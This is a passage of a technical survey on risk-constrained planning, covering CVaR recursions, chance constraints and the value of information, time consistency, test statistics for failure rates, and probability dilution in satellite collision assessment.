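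The counterexample has a single decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it receives 10. In state 1 it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The aim is to maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes. With the safe action, the worst half consists of the zeros, so the average is 0. With the gamble, it consists of the 20% of runs that pay −50 and 30% that pay 10, so the average is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

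The error comes from the order in which the agent and an imaginary opponent choose. CVaR is the result of a game in which the opponent shifts probability towards bad outcomes, here by up to a factor of two. In the real problem, the agent fixes its policy first. If it chooses the safe action, the opponent puts all the weight on state 1 and the value is 0. In the recursion, the agent chooses its action after the opponent has divided the weight between the states. If the opponent put all the weight on state 1, the agent would choose the gamble, which gives 40 on average. The opponent does best by putting 60% of the weight on state 1, because both actions then give a total of 4.

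The recursion for VaR avoids this problem because it has no opponent. The planner chooses both the action and how to divide the risk allowance, and makes both choices to raise the same value, so their order doesn't matter.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, Godbout and Durand (2025) proved that the value the recursion assigns to a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. An error can arise when the policy's action depends on the risk level. In the example, finding the true CVaR of the safe action means putting all the weight on state 1, which raises the risk level there to 100%. At that level, the recursion's policy would gamble instead. The recursion is accurate for a fixed policy whose actions depend only on the state.

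The recursion was also attractive because one table of actions was supposed to serve every initial risk level. Godbout and Durand show that this is impossible in general, at least for policies that don't randomise. In a version of the example with three actions, the best policies for initial risk levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach state 1 with a risk level of 50%, but each requires a different action there. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level.

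Planners can still optimise CVaR correctly by adding the running total to the state. They use the formula

CVaR of G = max over z of [z − E(max(z − G, 0))/α]

where G is the return and α is the fraction of worst outcomes. For each trial value z, the planner finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below z, and then it keeps the z that gives the highest result. Hau and colleagues note that their counterexample doesn't affect such methods. The price is the same large table that the target objective needs, plus a search over z.

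### CVaR when the agent is unsure where it is

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost with Performance Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) offers CVaR as an alternative to chance constraints in POMDPs. A chance constraint requires labeling every state "safe" or "dangerous", whereas this method uses each state's cost directly. At every step, the planner replaces the average cost under its current belief with the CVaR of that cost. If the agent believes it has a 5% chance of being in a state with a cost of 100, and the cost is otherwise 0, the average cost is 5, but the CVaR over the worst 10% is 50. The planner still adds up expected future costs in the usual way, so it avoids the faulty recursion and existing planning methods need no other change.

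The tests covered four simulated tasks, with 500 runs for each planner. In a pursuit game, entering a danger zone gained 10 points with probability 0.9 and lost 90 with probability 0.1, so the average was zero and an ordinary planner had no reason to stay out. One such planner averaged 4.03 steps per run in danger zones, compared with 0.04 when it used the CVaR cost. In a task of pushing an object past an obstacle, using the CVaR cost reduced collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per run but also reduced the share of runs that reached the goal from 64% to 33%.

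Pariente and Indelman didn't test a chance-constrained planner, so the results don't show which approach is better. Their method doesn't limit the probability of a violation. The CVaR cost is part of the objective, so the agent will accept danger if it expects a large enough reduction in cost elsewhere. The method evaluates each step separately, so it may underestimate the risk of a run in which high costs tend to occur together.

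The method also needs an accurate belief. Pariente and Indelman's error bound grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the fraction of worst outcomes included in the CVaR. When α is 10%, an error of one percentage point in the believed distribution of costs can change the CVaR by up to 10% of the range of possible costs, but the overall average by at most 1%.

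## When new information arrives

A chance constraint limits a probability, which changes when the planner learns something. The designer therefore has to decide whether the limit applies before or after the new information arrives. Suppose a risky action has a cost of 1 and fails only in a bad state, which has a probability of 10%. A safe action has a cost of 10 and never fails. The violation limit is 10%, and the planner minimises expected cost.

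A planner that doesn't know the state takes the lower-cost action, because a 10% chance of failure is within the limit. Suppose it can learn the state for free before it acts, and the limit applies after it does. It can still take the lower-cost action in the good state, but it has to take the safe action in the bad state, where the lower-cost action would certainly fail. Its expected cost rises from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, so it would accept up to 0.9 in added cost to avoid learning the state.

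If the limit applies only before the news arrives, the planner may take the cheap action in both states, because the overall chance of failure is still 10%. The expected cost stays at 1, but in one run out of ten the planner takes an action that is certain to fail, given the news.

### Free news with a negative value

The value of information is the expected cost without it minus the expected cost with it. In ordinary decision theory, free information never has a negative value, and perfect information is worth at least as much as a sample, such as the result of an imperfect test. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of a chance-constrained problem in which both values are negative and perfect information is worth less than a sample. The choice between the cheap and the safe action shows the same pattern if the limit applies after the news:

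| News | Chance of having to act safely | Expected cost | Value of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | – |
| Test that detects half of all bad states, with no false alarms | 5% | 1.45 | −0.45 |
| The true state | 10% | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| Vague report that moves the probability to 9% or 11% | 50% | 5.5 | −4.5 |

The vague report contains almost no information, but it causes the largest loss because it raises the probability above the limit half the time. A planner allowed to randomise would lose much less (0.41), because at 11% it could still take the cheap action ten times out of eleven.

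Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They noted that Blau had derived both results from what he called a basic chance-constrained model, and complained that he had only hinted at how the results related to the wider dispute between Bayesian and classical statistics. A defender of chance constraints can also point out that the original method chooses a whole decision rule in advance and limits that rule's probability of failure. Free information then can't hurt, because the planner can ignore it, but this reading also allows the planner to knowingly fail.

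In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) broadened the criticism, calling chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They compared chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner pays to correct a shortfall after it occurs. The two can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent, a distinction they took from Garstka. In the example above, an uninformed planner chooses the cheap action under either a 10% limit or a penalty of 50 for each failure, but the value of learning the state is very different in the two cases. Hogan and colleagues also found little evidence that people who applied chance constraints had taken the necessary care.

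In *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied that their critics had analysed their own simple example incorrectly, and supplied proofs. The arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on that example, even if Charnes and Cooper were right about it.

In 1985, Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by giving the chance-constrained planner a utility function, and in the new problem the anomaly disappeared. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that this problem was not equivalent to the original one, so it did not refute examples like Blau's. This agrees with Arzac's proof that no utility function can represent a limit fixed in advance. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate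 how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. The critics seem to be right on the narrow point, because maximising expected utility removes the anomaly only by replacing the limit with something else.

### Why a fixed penalty avoids the problem

Suppose the planner has no limit on its failure probability but incurs a penalty D for each failure. Without new information, it chooses between the risky action, with an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × D, and the safe one, which costs 10. If it knows that the state is bad, the risky action costs 1 + D and the safe one still costs 10.

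| Penalty D | Expected cost without news | Expected cost if it learns the state | Value of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 8.1 |

Free information never has negative value when the planner can ignore it and act as it would have otherwise. A chance constraint applied after the information arrives can remove this option, because bad news can make a previously permitted action forbidden. Maximizing the probability of reaching a target avoids this problem, because free information can only raise that probability or leave it unchanged.

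The penalty also explains what is odd about the limit. Without news, the safe action costs 9 more per run and prevents a failure in one run out of ten, so each prevented failure costs 90. Once the planner knows the state is bad, preventing the failure costs only 9. A planner with a penalty between 9 and 90 therefore takes the cheap action without news and the safe one after bad news.

A limit that applies after the news leads to exactly the same actions, but it assigns a negative value to learning the state. The objective includes the extra 0.9 in cost but not the reduction in failures from 10% to zero.

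### An owner who would rather not inspect

This can be a practical problem when a regulator sets the limit and someone else pays for meeting it. Pozzi, Malings and Minca studied single decisions of this kind. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extended the analysis to maintenance over time.

In the main example, an intact component has a 4% chance of becoming damaged at each step, and a damaged one has a 12% chance of failing. Failure costs the owner 1 and a repair costs 0.5, while society puts the cost of a repair at only about 0.25. The regulator therefore requires a repair whenever the probability of damage is above 35%, but the owner would prefer to wait until it reached about 60%.

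As long as the component keeps working and nobody inspects it, the probability of damage levels off at one third, just below the 35% threshold, so the owner never has to repair it before it fails. A noisy sensor would sometimes push the estimate above the threshold and force a repair. Li and Pozzi calculate that, just below the threshold, a single free reading is worth about −0.08 to the owner, a loss equal to 16% of the cost of a repair. Just above the threshold, the owner must repair the component and would pay far more for a reading than its accuracy justifies, because it might bring the estimate back below 35%.

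The sensor never harms society here, because the regulator's rule minimises society's costs. Its value can be negative for the owner because the regulator weighs the owner's costs differently than the owner does. Li and Pozzi find that the owner has less reason to avoid information if the regulator adjusts the rule to the quality of the monitoring. The best threshold for society rises to 44% with the noisy sensor in permanent use, and to 52% with a more accurate one. A regulator could also make inspections compulsory.

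### When the rest of the plan stops being optimal

Applying the limit only before the news arrives avoids these problems but makes the planner inconsistent over time. If the planner learned that the state was bad and then planned again with a fresh 10% limit, it would reject the action its original plan prescribed. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

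*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that a limit on the expected frequency of visits to bad states can have this effect. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) retell Haviv's example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. With probability one half, it enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state with two options. Option a pays $10 per step and keeps the average within the limit. Option b pays $20 per step but puts the agent in bad states 10% of the time.

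Calculated from the start, option b breaks the limit, because 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. The agent therefore has to plan for option a. But an agent that started at the choice would take option b, which pays twice as much and stays below 12.5%. An agent that follows the original plan turns down $10 per step because of a bad outcome it already knows it has avoided.

Chong and colleagues reply that the plan is still optimal, but for a different limit. The unlucky half of the runs uses up 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. That leaves 2.5 points for the other half, so the limit at the choice is 2.5%/0.5 = 5%, which option b exceeds. They accept that this may not satisfy Haviv, because the limit still depends on events that can no longer happen.

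The adjustment can also go the other way. Chong and colleagues describe someone who may win a lottery and wants to limit the risk of going broke. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, use a version with a 10% chance of winning and a 30% limit on the probability of bankruptcy:

| Outcome and choice | Enjoyment | Chance of bankruptcy |
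|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win and save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose and squander | 20 | 40% |
| Lose and save | 10 | 20% |

The best plan at the start is to squander the money after a win and save after a loss. Its average enjoyment is 14, compared with 12 for always saving. Squandering makes bankruptcy certain after a win, but a win has only a 10% chance, so the overall chance of bankruptcy is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, which is within the 30% limit. A planner that applied the limit again after a win would save instead. Chow and Pavone call such inconsistent behaviour irrational.

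### Consistency without caution

One response is to attribute the inconsistency to the choice of state. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) shows that adding a probability constraint makes plans inconsistent in the usual state, but that a suitably enlarged state restores consistency. The planner can, for example, carry the remaining requirement forward as part of the state. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) applies this to a dam that has to meet a requirement with a probability of 90%. In simulations, the policy met the requirement in 89.6% of runs from the start and in 90.2% of runs started at step 3 with the requirement again at 90%.

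Carrying the allowance forward makes the planner keep to its plan, but it doesn't make the plan more cautious. In the choice between the cheap and the safe action, the planner can divide its 10% allowance into 0% after good news and 100% after bad news, because 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% = 10%. After bad news, it then takes the cheap action, since a 100% allowance permits any probability of failure.

The same is true of the lottery. Chow and Pavone report that their method, which includes a risk allowance in the state, leads to saving in both cases, with an average enjoyment of 12. This appears to be a mistake, because their conditions also permit an allowance of 100% after a win and 20% after a loss, and that plan has a higher average of 14.

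Haviv preferred a stricter rule, the sample-path constraint, which requires the limit to hold in every run, not only on average. It would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money. But no policy satisfies it in Haviv's example, because half of all runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. The rule is even stricter when the constraint concerns a single failure. Each run either contains a failure or doesn't, so the agent may never risk one.

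Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent can control. In Haviv's example, this means applying the 12.5% limit to the two options and ignoring the unlucky region, so the agent can choose option b. That is reasonable if the limit is a standard for good decisions. But if it caps total harm, such as pollution, the agent would exceed it, averaging 15%.

### A rover that drives onto the rocks

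In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in POMDPs. In their example, a rover has to get through a cave. The most rewarding tunnel has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10 for wheel damage. The expected total cost may be at most 5. Before entering, the rover gets a terrain reading that is correct 80% of the time.

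Half of the readings indicate rocks, and the expected cost of entering is then 0.8 × 10 = 8. After the other readings, it is 2. The average is 5, which meets the limit of 5, so the best plan is to enter whatever the reading. In half of its runs, the rover therefore enters the tunnel at an expected cost of 8, which is above the limit, even though a lower-cost option is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

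Their limit is on an expected cost, but the result carries over to a failure probability when each run incurs a single fixed cost or none. If the rover can damage its wheels only once, at a cost of 10, limiting the expected cost to 5 limits the probability of damage to 50%. After a reading that indicates rocks, the rover proceeds with an 80% chance of damage. Designers can put any chance constraint into this form by flagging the first violation, as in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026). If costs vary in size or can recur, an expected cost of 8 doesn't correspond to any particular probability of failure.

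### A limit at every step

Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the limit again after every observation. At each point in the run, a policy has to satisfy

expected cost of the actions taken so far + expected future cost ≤ original limit

The planner counts each past action at the cost the agent expected when it took that action. It starts with a budget equal to the limit and subtracts each action's expected cost, then divides the result by the discount factor if costs are discounted. The expected cost of any further plan must not exceed the remaining budget. Unlike the replanning controllers that start each plan with a new budget, this planner keeps the agent from using the same budget twice.

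When the rover sees signs of rocks, it still has its full budget of 5, so it can't enter a tunnel with an expected cost of 8. Randomising no longer helps, because every action the agent might pick must meet the limit on its own. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the recursive limits, some optimal policy is deterministic. They also prove that Bellman's principle holds once the state includes the remaining budget.

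They compared their planner with a near-optimal one for the ordinary limit, and with a version of the latter that replanned at every step using its updated belief and remaining budget. A run counts as a violation if the remaining budget becomes negative:

| Task | Violations, ordinary limit | Reward, ordinary limit | Violations, replanning | Reward, replanning | Reward, recursive limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
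| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Listening for a tiger | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, small | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
| Three tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

The planner with recursive limits had no violations in any task. The violation rates for the ordinary limit need careful interpretation, because that planner was required only to keep the average cost within the limit, which it roughly did. In the three-tunnel task, for example, its average cost was 1.01 against a limit of 1.

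Reward was lower in every task under the recursive limits, by 2% in the medium rock-sampling task and by as much as 36% with three tunnels and 39% in the large rock-sampling task. Part of this loss comes from the algorithm rather than the limits. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit so high that it no longer mattered, their planner matched a standard unconstrained planner in both cave tasks, but in the medium rock-sampling task it earned only 14.9, against the standard planner's 23.9 in the same computing time. The losses in the cave tasks are therefore the best evidence of how much the limits themselves reduce reward.

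Ho and colleagues expect probability constraints to benefit from recursive limits as well. But a recursive limit applies after new information arrives, so it brings back Blau's problem. In the choice between the cheap and the safe action, it forbids the cheap action in the bad state and raises the expected cost to 1.9. The simplified cave shows the same effect. If the rover never received a reading, entering the tunnel would have an expected cost of 5 and a reward of 12. Because a reading arrives before the rover can enter, the highest reward it can achieve under recursive limits is 10.

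### An error or a commitment

The cave results also show the value of being able to keep to a plan. A rover that commits to entering the tunnel earns 12. One that accounts from the start for applying the limit again later takes an initial detour, with a penalty of 5, and earns 10. One that sets off for the tunnel but replans when it detects signs of rocks averages about 6. This last rover does worst because it makes a plan that it will not carry out. A designer who intends the agent to replan should therefore build the later limits into the first plan.

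Whether the committed rover makes a mistake depends on the purpose of the limit. Suppose a company runs 1,000 rovers and can repair up to 500 sets of wheels. The repair shop can fix the same number of rovers regardless of which ones come back damaged or whether they had seen the rocks. The original plan makes the best use of the shop's capacity, and a rover that turned back would give up reward without any benefit. The inconsistency is harmless here because the company never wanted each rover to meet the limit separately.

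The case for commitment is much weaker if the limit stands in for a harm to which nobody has assigned a cost. The designer may have accepted a 10% chance of failure because preventing each failure would have cost 90. That reason doesn't justify letting a failure happen when the agent can prevent it for 9. Fiacchini and colleagues' objection about the flat tyre applies here, most strongly when the failure would injure a person.

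## When the stated probability is wrong

A chance constraint limits the violation probability that the planner calculates, which can differ greatly from the system's actual failure rate. The planner may assume the wrong error distribution or check the constraint at the wrong times, and tests may be too short to reveal the mistake. Poor data can also make the risk look low even when the arithmetic is correct.

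### Heavier tails

A vehicle passing a wall with a position error of 0.5 m (one standard deviation) needs a margin of 1.65 m to keep its risk at one step to 0.05%, if the errors are normally distributed. Suppose they instead follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. This distribution is also symmetric with a single peak, but very large errors are much more common:

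| Margin | Risk with normal errors | Risk with Student t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 m | 1% | 1.4% |
| 1.55 m | 0.1% | 0.64% |
| 1.65 m | 0.05% | 0.54% |
| 1.86 m | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| 2.38 m | 0.0001% | 0.19% |

The mistake gets worse as the limit gets stricter. With a limit of 5%, the normal formula would give a wider margin than necessary, but with a limit of one in a million, the true risk is about 1,900 times the limit. If the vehicle keeps a margin of 1.65 m for 20 independent steps, the planner calculates a total risk of 1%, but the true total is about 10%.

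The mean and standard deviation can't reveal the problem, because they are the same for both distributions. Detecting it requires observing large errors, which are rare even under the Student t distribution. A sample of 100 measured errors has a 58% chance of containing none beyond 1.65 m in the direction of the wall.

### Between one check and the next

Most planners check the constraints only at discrete times. A vehicle that travels at 2 m/s and checks its path twice a second moves 1 m between checks, so a thin fence can fit between two safe positions. The path can also cut through the corner of a building if the vehicle is to the left of the building at one check and beyond its far end at the next.

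For a rectangular obstacle, the planner can require the vehicle to be beyond the same side at both ends of each step, so that the straight line between those two positions also stays beyond that side. To turn a corner, the vehicle then needs a checked position beyond both adjacent sides, which makes the path slightly longer.

Random disturbances also act between checks. Suppose a vehicle drives parallel to a wall at a planned distance of 1.16 m. Its error starts at zero and drifts like Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, until its standard deviation reaches 0.5 m. The risk of being beyond the wall at the end is 1%, but the risk of touching it at some point is 2%. Once a path reaches the wall, it is equally likely to end on either side, so paths that touch the wall and come back are as likely as paths that end beyond it. Doubling the risk at the end therefore gives the risk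 over the whole drive. This rule doesn't apply directly to a vehicle that steers back towards its planned path.

### What a clean test record proves

The figure of 300 clean runs for a 1% limit is one case of a general rule. The chance of no failures in n independent runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n, so n clean runs support only a bound of 3/n at 95% confidence. Each failure in the test raises the bound:

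| Failures in n runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Runs needed to support a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,049 |

A system has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and with a rate of 0.1% it has a 74% chance.

The runs also have to be independent and typical of later use. If a delivery robot slips only on ice, and 1% of days are icy, 300 runs on one mild day provide almost no evidence about the risk over a year.

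### Picking the luckiest policy

Suppose a developer has 100 policies that each fail in 2% of runs, and tests each one 200 times. About 24 will have at most two failures and so appear to meet a 1% limit. There is an 83% chance that at least one will have no failures, and the developer would naturally choose that one.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy again. If it completes 299 new runs without a failure, the usual 95% confidence applies, because the new runs played no part in the choice. To rely on the first round of tests alone, the developer would have to allow for the chance that any of the 100 policies gave a misleading result, and each policy would need 757 runs without a failure.

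Tuning a safety margin on samples is also a form of selection, but a mild one if the planner adjusts only one number. Hou and Roald (2020), in *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow*, scheduled electricity generation with a margin of s standard deviations on every limit in the network. They solved the problem for a trial value of s, counted violations in 10,000 samples, and raised or lowered s until the violation rate matched the target. They then measured the rate in 100,000 new samples. For target joint violation rates of 10%, 5% and 1%, the average rate was never more than 0.01 percentage points above the target.

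These figures are averages over 20 repetitions. With 10,000 samples, a measured rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so about half of the individual schedules probably exceed the limit slightly. To be 95% confident of meeting a 1% limit, a planner would have to tune the measured rate to about 0.84%.

The same selection occurs when a planner compares routes. Suppose 50 routes all have a true risk of 2%, and the planner's risk estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest estimate will average about 0.9%, so the planner will usually find a route that seems to meet a 1% limit. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

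### Worse data, lower risk

Satellite operators calculate a collision probability when two objects are due to pass close to each other. They combine the errors in the two estimated positions into one distribution for the distance and direction between the objects. They usually consider only the plane perpendicular to the objects' relative velocity. The collision probability is the share of the distribution inside a circle whose radius R is the objects' combined radius. If the objects are predicted to meet exactly, and the error has the same standard deviation S in both directions,

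P(collision) = 1 − e^(−R²/(2S²))

The results for a combined radius of 10 m are:

| Position error S | Predicted miss of 0 m | Predicted miss of 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 39% | 0.001% |
| 35 m | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 100 m | 0.50% | 0.44% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | 0.005% |

With a predicted miss of 50 m, increasing the error at first raises the calculated collision probability, because a collision becomes plausible. Increasing it further lowers the probability, because the distribution spreads so widely that very little of it lies inside the circle. With an error of 1,000 m, the operator calculates a 99.995% chance of safety even if the objects are heading straight for each other.

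*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines probability dilution, in which greater uncertainty about satellites' positions can lower the calculated probability of a collision. They point out that position errors are usually hundreds of metres while satellites are only metres across, so errors more than ten times the two satellites' combined size are normal. When the error is ten times the combined size, the calculated probability that they will not collide is at least 99.5%, regardless of the tracking data.

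Dilution occurs because the dangerous region is bounded. Near a thin post, a larger error can lower the calculated risk. A long wall doesn't cause dilution, because for a vehicle whose expected path stays clear of the wall, a larger error always raises the calculated risk, up to 50%.

Balch and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a satellite's path from randomness in the path itself. If an operator fired a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, a satellite on a collision course really would be more likely to miss, because its path would vary more. Recalculating the path from worse data doesn't make a miss more likely, because the satellite's actual path stays the same.

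A stricter threshold helps only up to a point. Balch and colleagues studied a group at NASA that treated a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. With an error of ten times the combined radius, this threshold would flag 91.2% of head-on collisions. At twenty times the radius, it would flag 64.8%, and above about 34 times it would flag none, because no data could produce a probability that high.

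### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues also proved a general theorem about methods that describe uncertainty about a fixed quantity θ with a probability distribution. They assume that the distribution has a density with a finite maximum, as most do in practice. Then for any true value of θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and yet satisfies

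P(the data give A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p

The claim "θ is in A" is false, but the method will almost always be nearly certain of it.

The proof takes a region around the true value. Since the density has a maximum, a small enough region receives very little probability, and everything outside it receives the rest. Suppose a table is exactly 100 cm long and a measurement has a standard deviation of 1 cm. With no other information, the usual distribution for the length is normal and centred on the measurement. Whatever the measurement, this distribution gives the range from 99.99 to 100.01 cm a probability of at most 0.8%, so the false claim that the length is outside this range gets at least 99.2%.

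The first objection to the theorem is that nobody would be misled by this claim. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, write that such sets matter only if one of them answers a practical question. They found the most extreme cases when the quantity of interest was a non-linear function of several unknowns. In one example, the quantity was the ratio of two means, and its true value was 10. Even with 100 observations for each mean, the range from 6 to 14 had a probability of 5% or less in more than 80% of datasets. The distance between two satellites is also a non-linear function of several unknowns, in this case two coordinates.

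Others blame the starting assumption. The standard calculation is Bayesian with a flat prior, which treats every relative position in the plane as equally likely before tracking. Because far more of the plane is distant than near, this prior favours large distances. Martin, who coauthored the theorem, writes in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) that he sees no cause for concern when a genuine prior is available.

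Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, avoid the flat prior by working with the distance directly. Their confidence in a collision is the probability of observing a distance larger than the one observed if the true distance were exactly R. With R = 2, an observed distance of 5 and an error of 2.5, this confidence is 22%, compared with about 5% from the standard calculation. In their simulations of satellites only just on a collision course, their method gave more than 95% confidence in safety in only 5% of datasets, while the standard calculation did so more often as the noise increased.

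### Missed collisions and false alarms

Critics and defenders of collision probability are concerned with different frequencies. If true relative positions are spread evenly over the plane, 0.005% of encounters with an error of 1,000 m and a predicted miss distance of zero end in a collision, so the calculated probability is correct as a long-run frequency. But an operator who acts only when the probability is above 0.044% will not act to prevent any of those collisions.

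To act on 95% of impending collisions when the error is 1,000 m, the operator would have to move the satellite whenever the predicted miss distance was below about 2.45 km. If positions are spread evenly, this would take about 63,000 manoeuvres for each collision avoided, compared with about 630 when the error is 100 m.

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman defend the standard calculation on practical grounds. Every manoeuvre carries risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupts the satellite's work, so they think operators need positive evidence of danger before acting. They compare a diluted probability to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but nobody has established that they are far apart. Hejduk and his colleagues accept that a low diluted probability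 does not guarantee safety, but conclude that operators should use it like any other probability when deciding whether to manoeuvre.

This reply is strongest if the calculated probabilities match real frequencies. Whether they do depends on the flat prior, which treats all positions as equally likely because there is no reason to favour one over another, but that doesn't make them equally frequent. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman combined the probabilities for the Hubble Space Telescope's encounters from 2021 to 2024 and got a total collision probability of about 1.2%. They warn against reading this as 12 collisions in 1,000 such periods.

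Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position and manoeuvring whenever the two regions come within the combined radius of each other. If each region extends four standard deviations, it contains the true position in 99.9% of cases, and a pair on a collision course goes undetected at most 0.227% of the time. These figures hold however poor the data are, provided the errors are normal and unbiased and the operator knows their size. Larger errors enlarge the regions and cause more alarms. Operators can often wait for more tracking data, which shrinks the regions, before committing to a manoeuvre.

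Hejduk and Snow complain in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (2024) that many proposed replacements for collision probability cover the theory but not the practical questions. NASA still uses collision probability to judge compliance with its requirements, according to its *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024).

### Limits that hold for every distribution in a set

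A planner that doesn't trust its error distribution can require the violation limit to hold for every distribution in a chosen set. This is a distributionally robust chance constraint. If the set contains all distributions with a given mean and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality gives the margin from a wall:

d ≥ σ × √((1 − δ)/δ)

The less the planner assumes, the wider the margin has to be. For an error of 0.5 m:

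| Assumption about the errors | Margin for a 1% limit | Margin for a 0.05% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.16 m | 1.65 m |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 1.31 m | 3.73 m |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 2.36 m | 10.5 m |
| Known mean and standard deviation only | 4.97 m | 22.4 m |

The last row protects against a very odd distribution. In the worst case for the 1% limit, the vehicle is 5 cm too far from the wall in 99% of runs and 4.97 m too close in the other 1%. Hou and Roald note that such bounds are usually exact for only one distribution in the set, so plans based on them tend to be too cautious and expensive. In a passage 3 m wide, the vehicle would have no room even if the distribution were assumed to have a single symmetric peak.

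Wang, Hoang and Gros (2024), in *Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems with Chance Constraints*, apply the same idea to a controller that replans. They use a multidimensional version of Chebyshev's inequality, and their guarantee holds for any disturbance distribution whose exact mean and covariance are known. A designer normally has to estimate both, which is harder when the distribution has heavy tails because a few large errors strongly affect the estimated spread.

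A smaller set of distributions, such as the plausible ones in Lu and Yi's certificates, allows narrower margins, but the guarantee fails if the set leaves out the true distribution.

### Percentiles over uncertain models

Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proposed another approach in 2010 for MDPs with uncertain rewards or transition probabilities. The planner has a probability distribution over possible models and chooses the policy that maximizes the level of expected return reached with, say, 95% probability across those models. Some versions of this problem can be solved efficiently, such as one with normally distributed uncertainty about the rewards, while others are intractable.

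The same percentile criterion can apply to a violation limit. Suppose a policy fails once in 200 test runs and the planner starts with a flat prior over its failure rate. The average failure rate over all plausible models is then 2/202, or 0.99%, so the policy seems to meet a 1% limit. But the true rate has a 40% chance of being above 1%. A planner that required the limit to hold with 95% probability would reject the policy, because the 95th percentile of the failure rate is about 2.3%.

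The answer still depends on the prior. If every model the planner considers has normal errors, a high percentile does not protect against errors that follow a Student t distribution.

### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin from past errors without assuming any shape for their distribution. The designer gives each past run a score, such as its largest error, and ranks the scores. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 500 past runs, the probability that the new score is no larger than the 451st smallest past score is therefore at least 451/501, or just over 90%.

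Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, used conformal prediction to control a simulated inverted pendulum over 100 steps with a 10% violation limit for the whole run. They estimated the typical spread at each step from 250 recorded disturbance sequences and calibrated the bound on 500 others. Each sequence gets one score, its largest error relative to that spread, so they don't need Boole's inequality to combine the steps. On the same problem, combining Chebyshev's inequality with Boole's gives a region that extends 49 standard deviations at every step.

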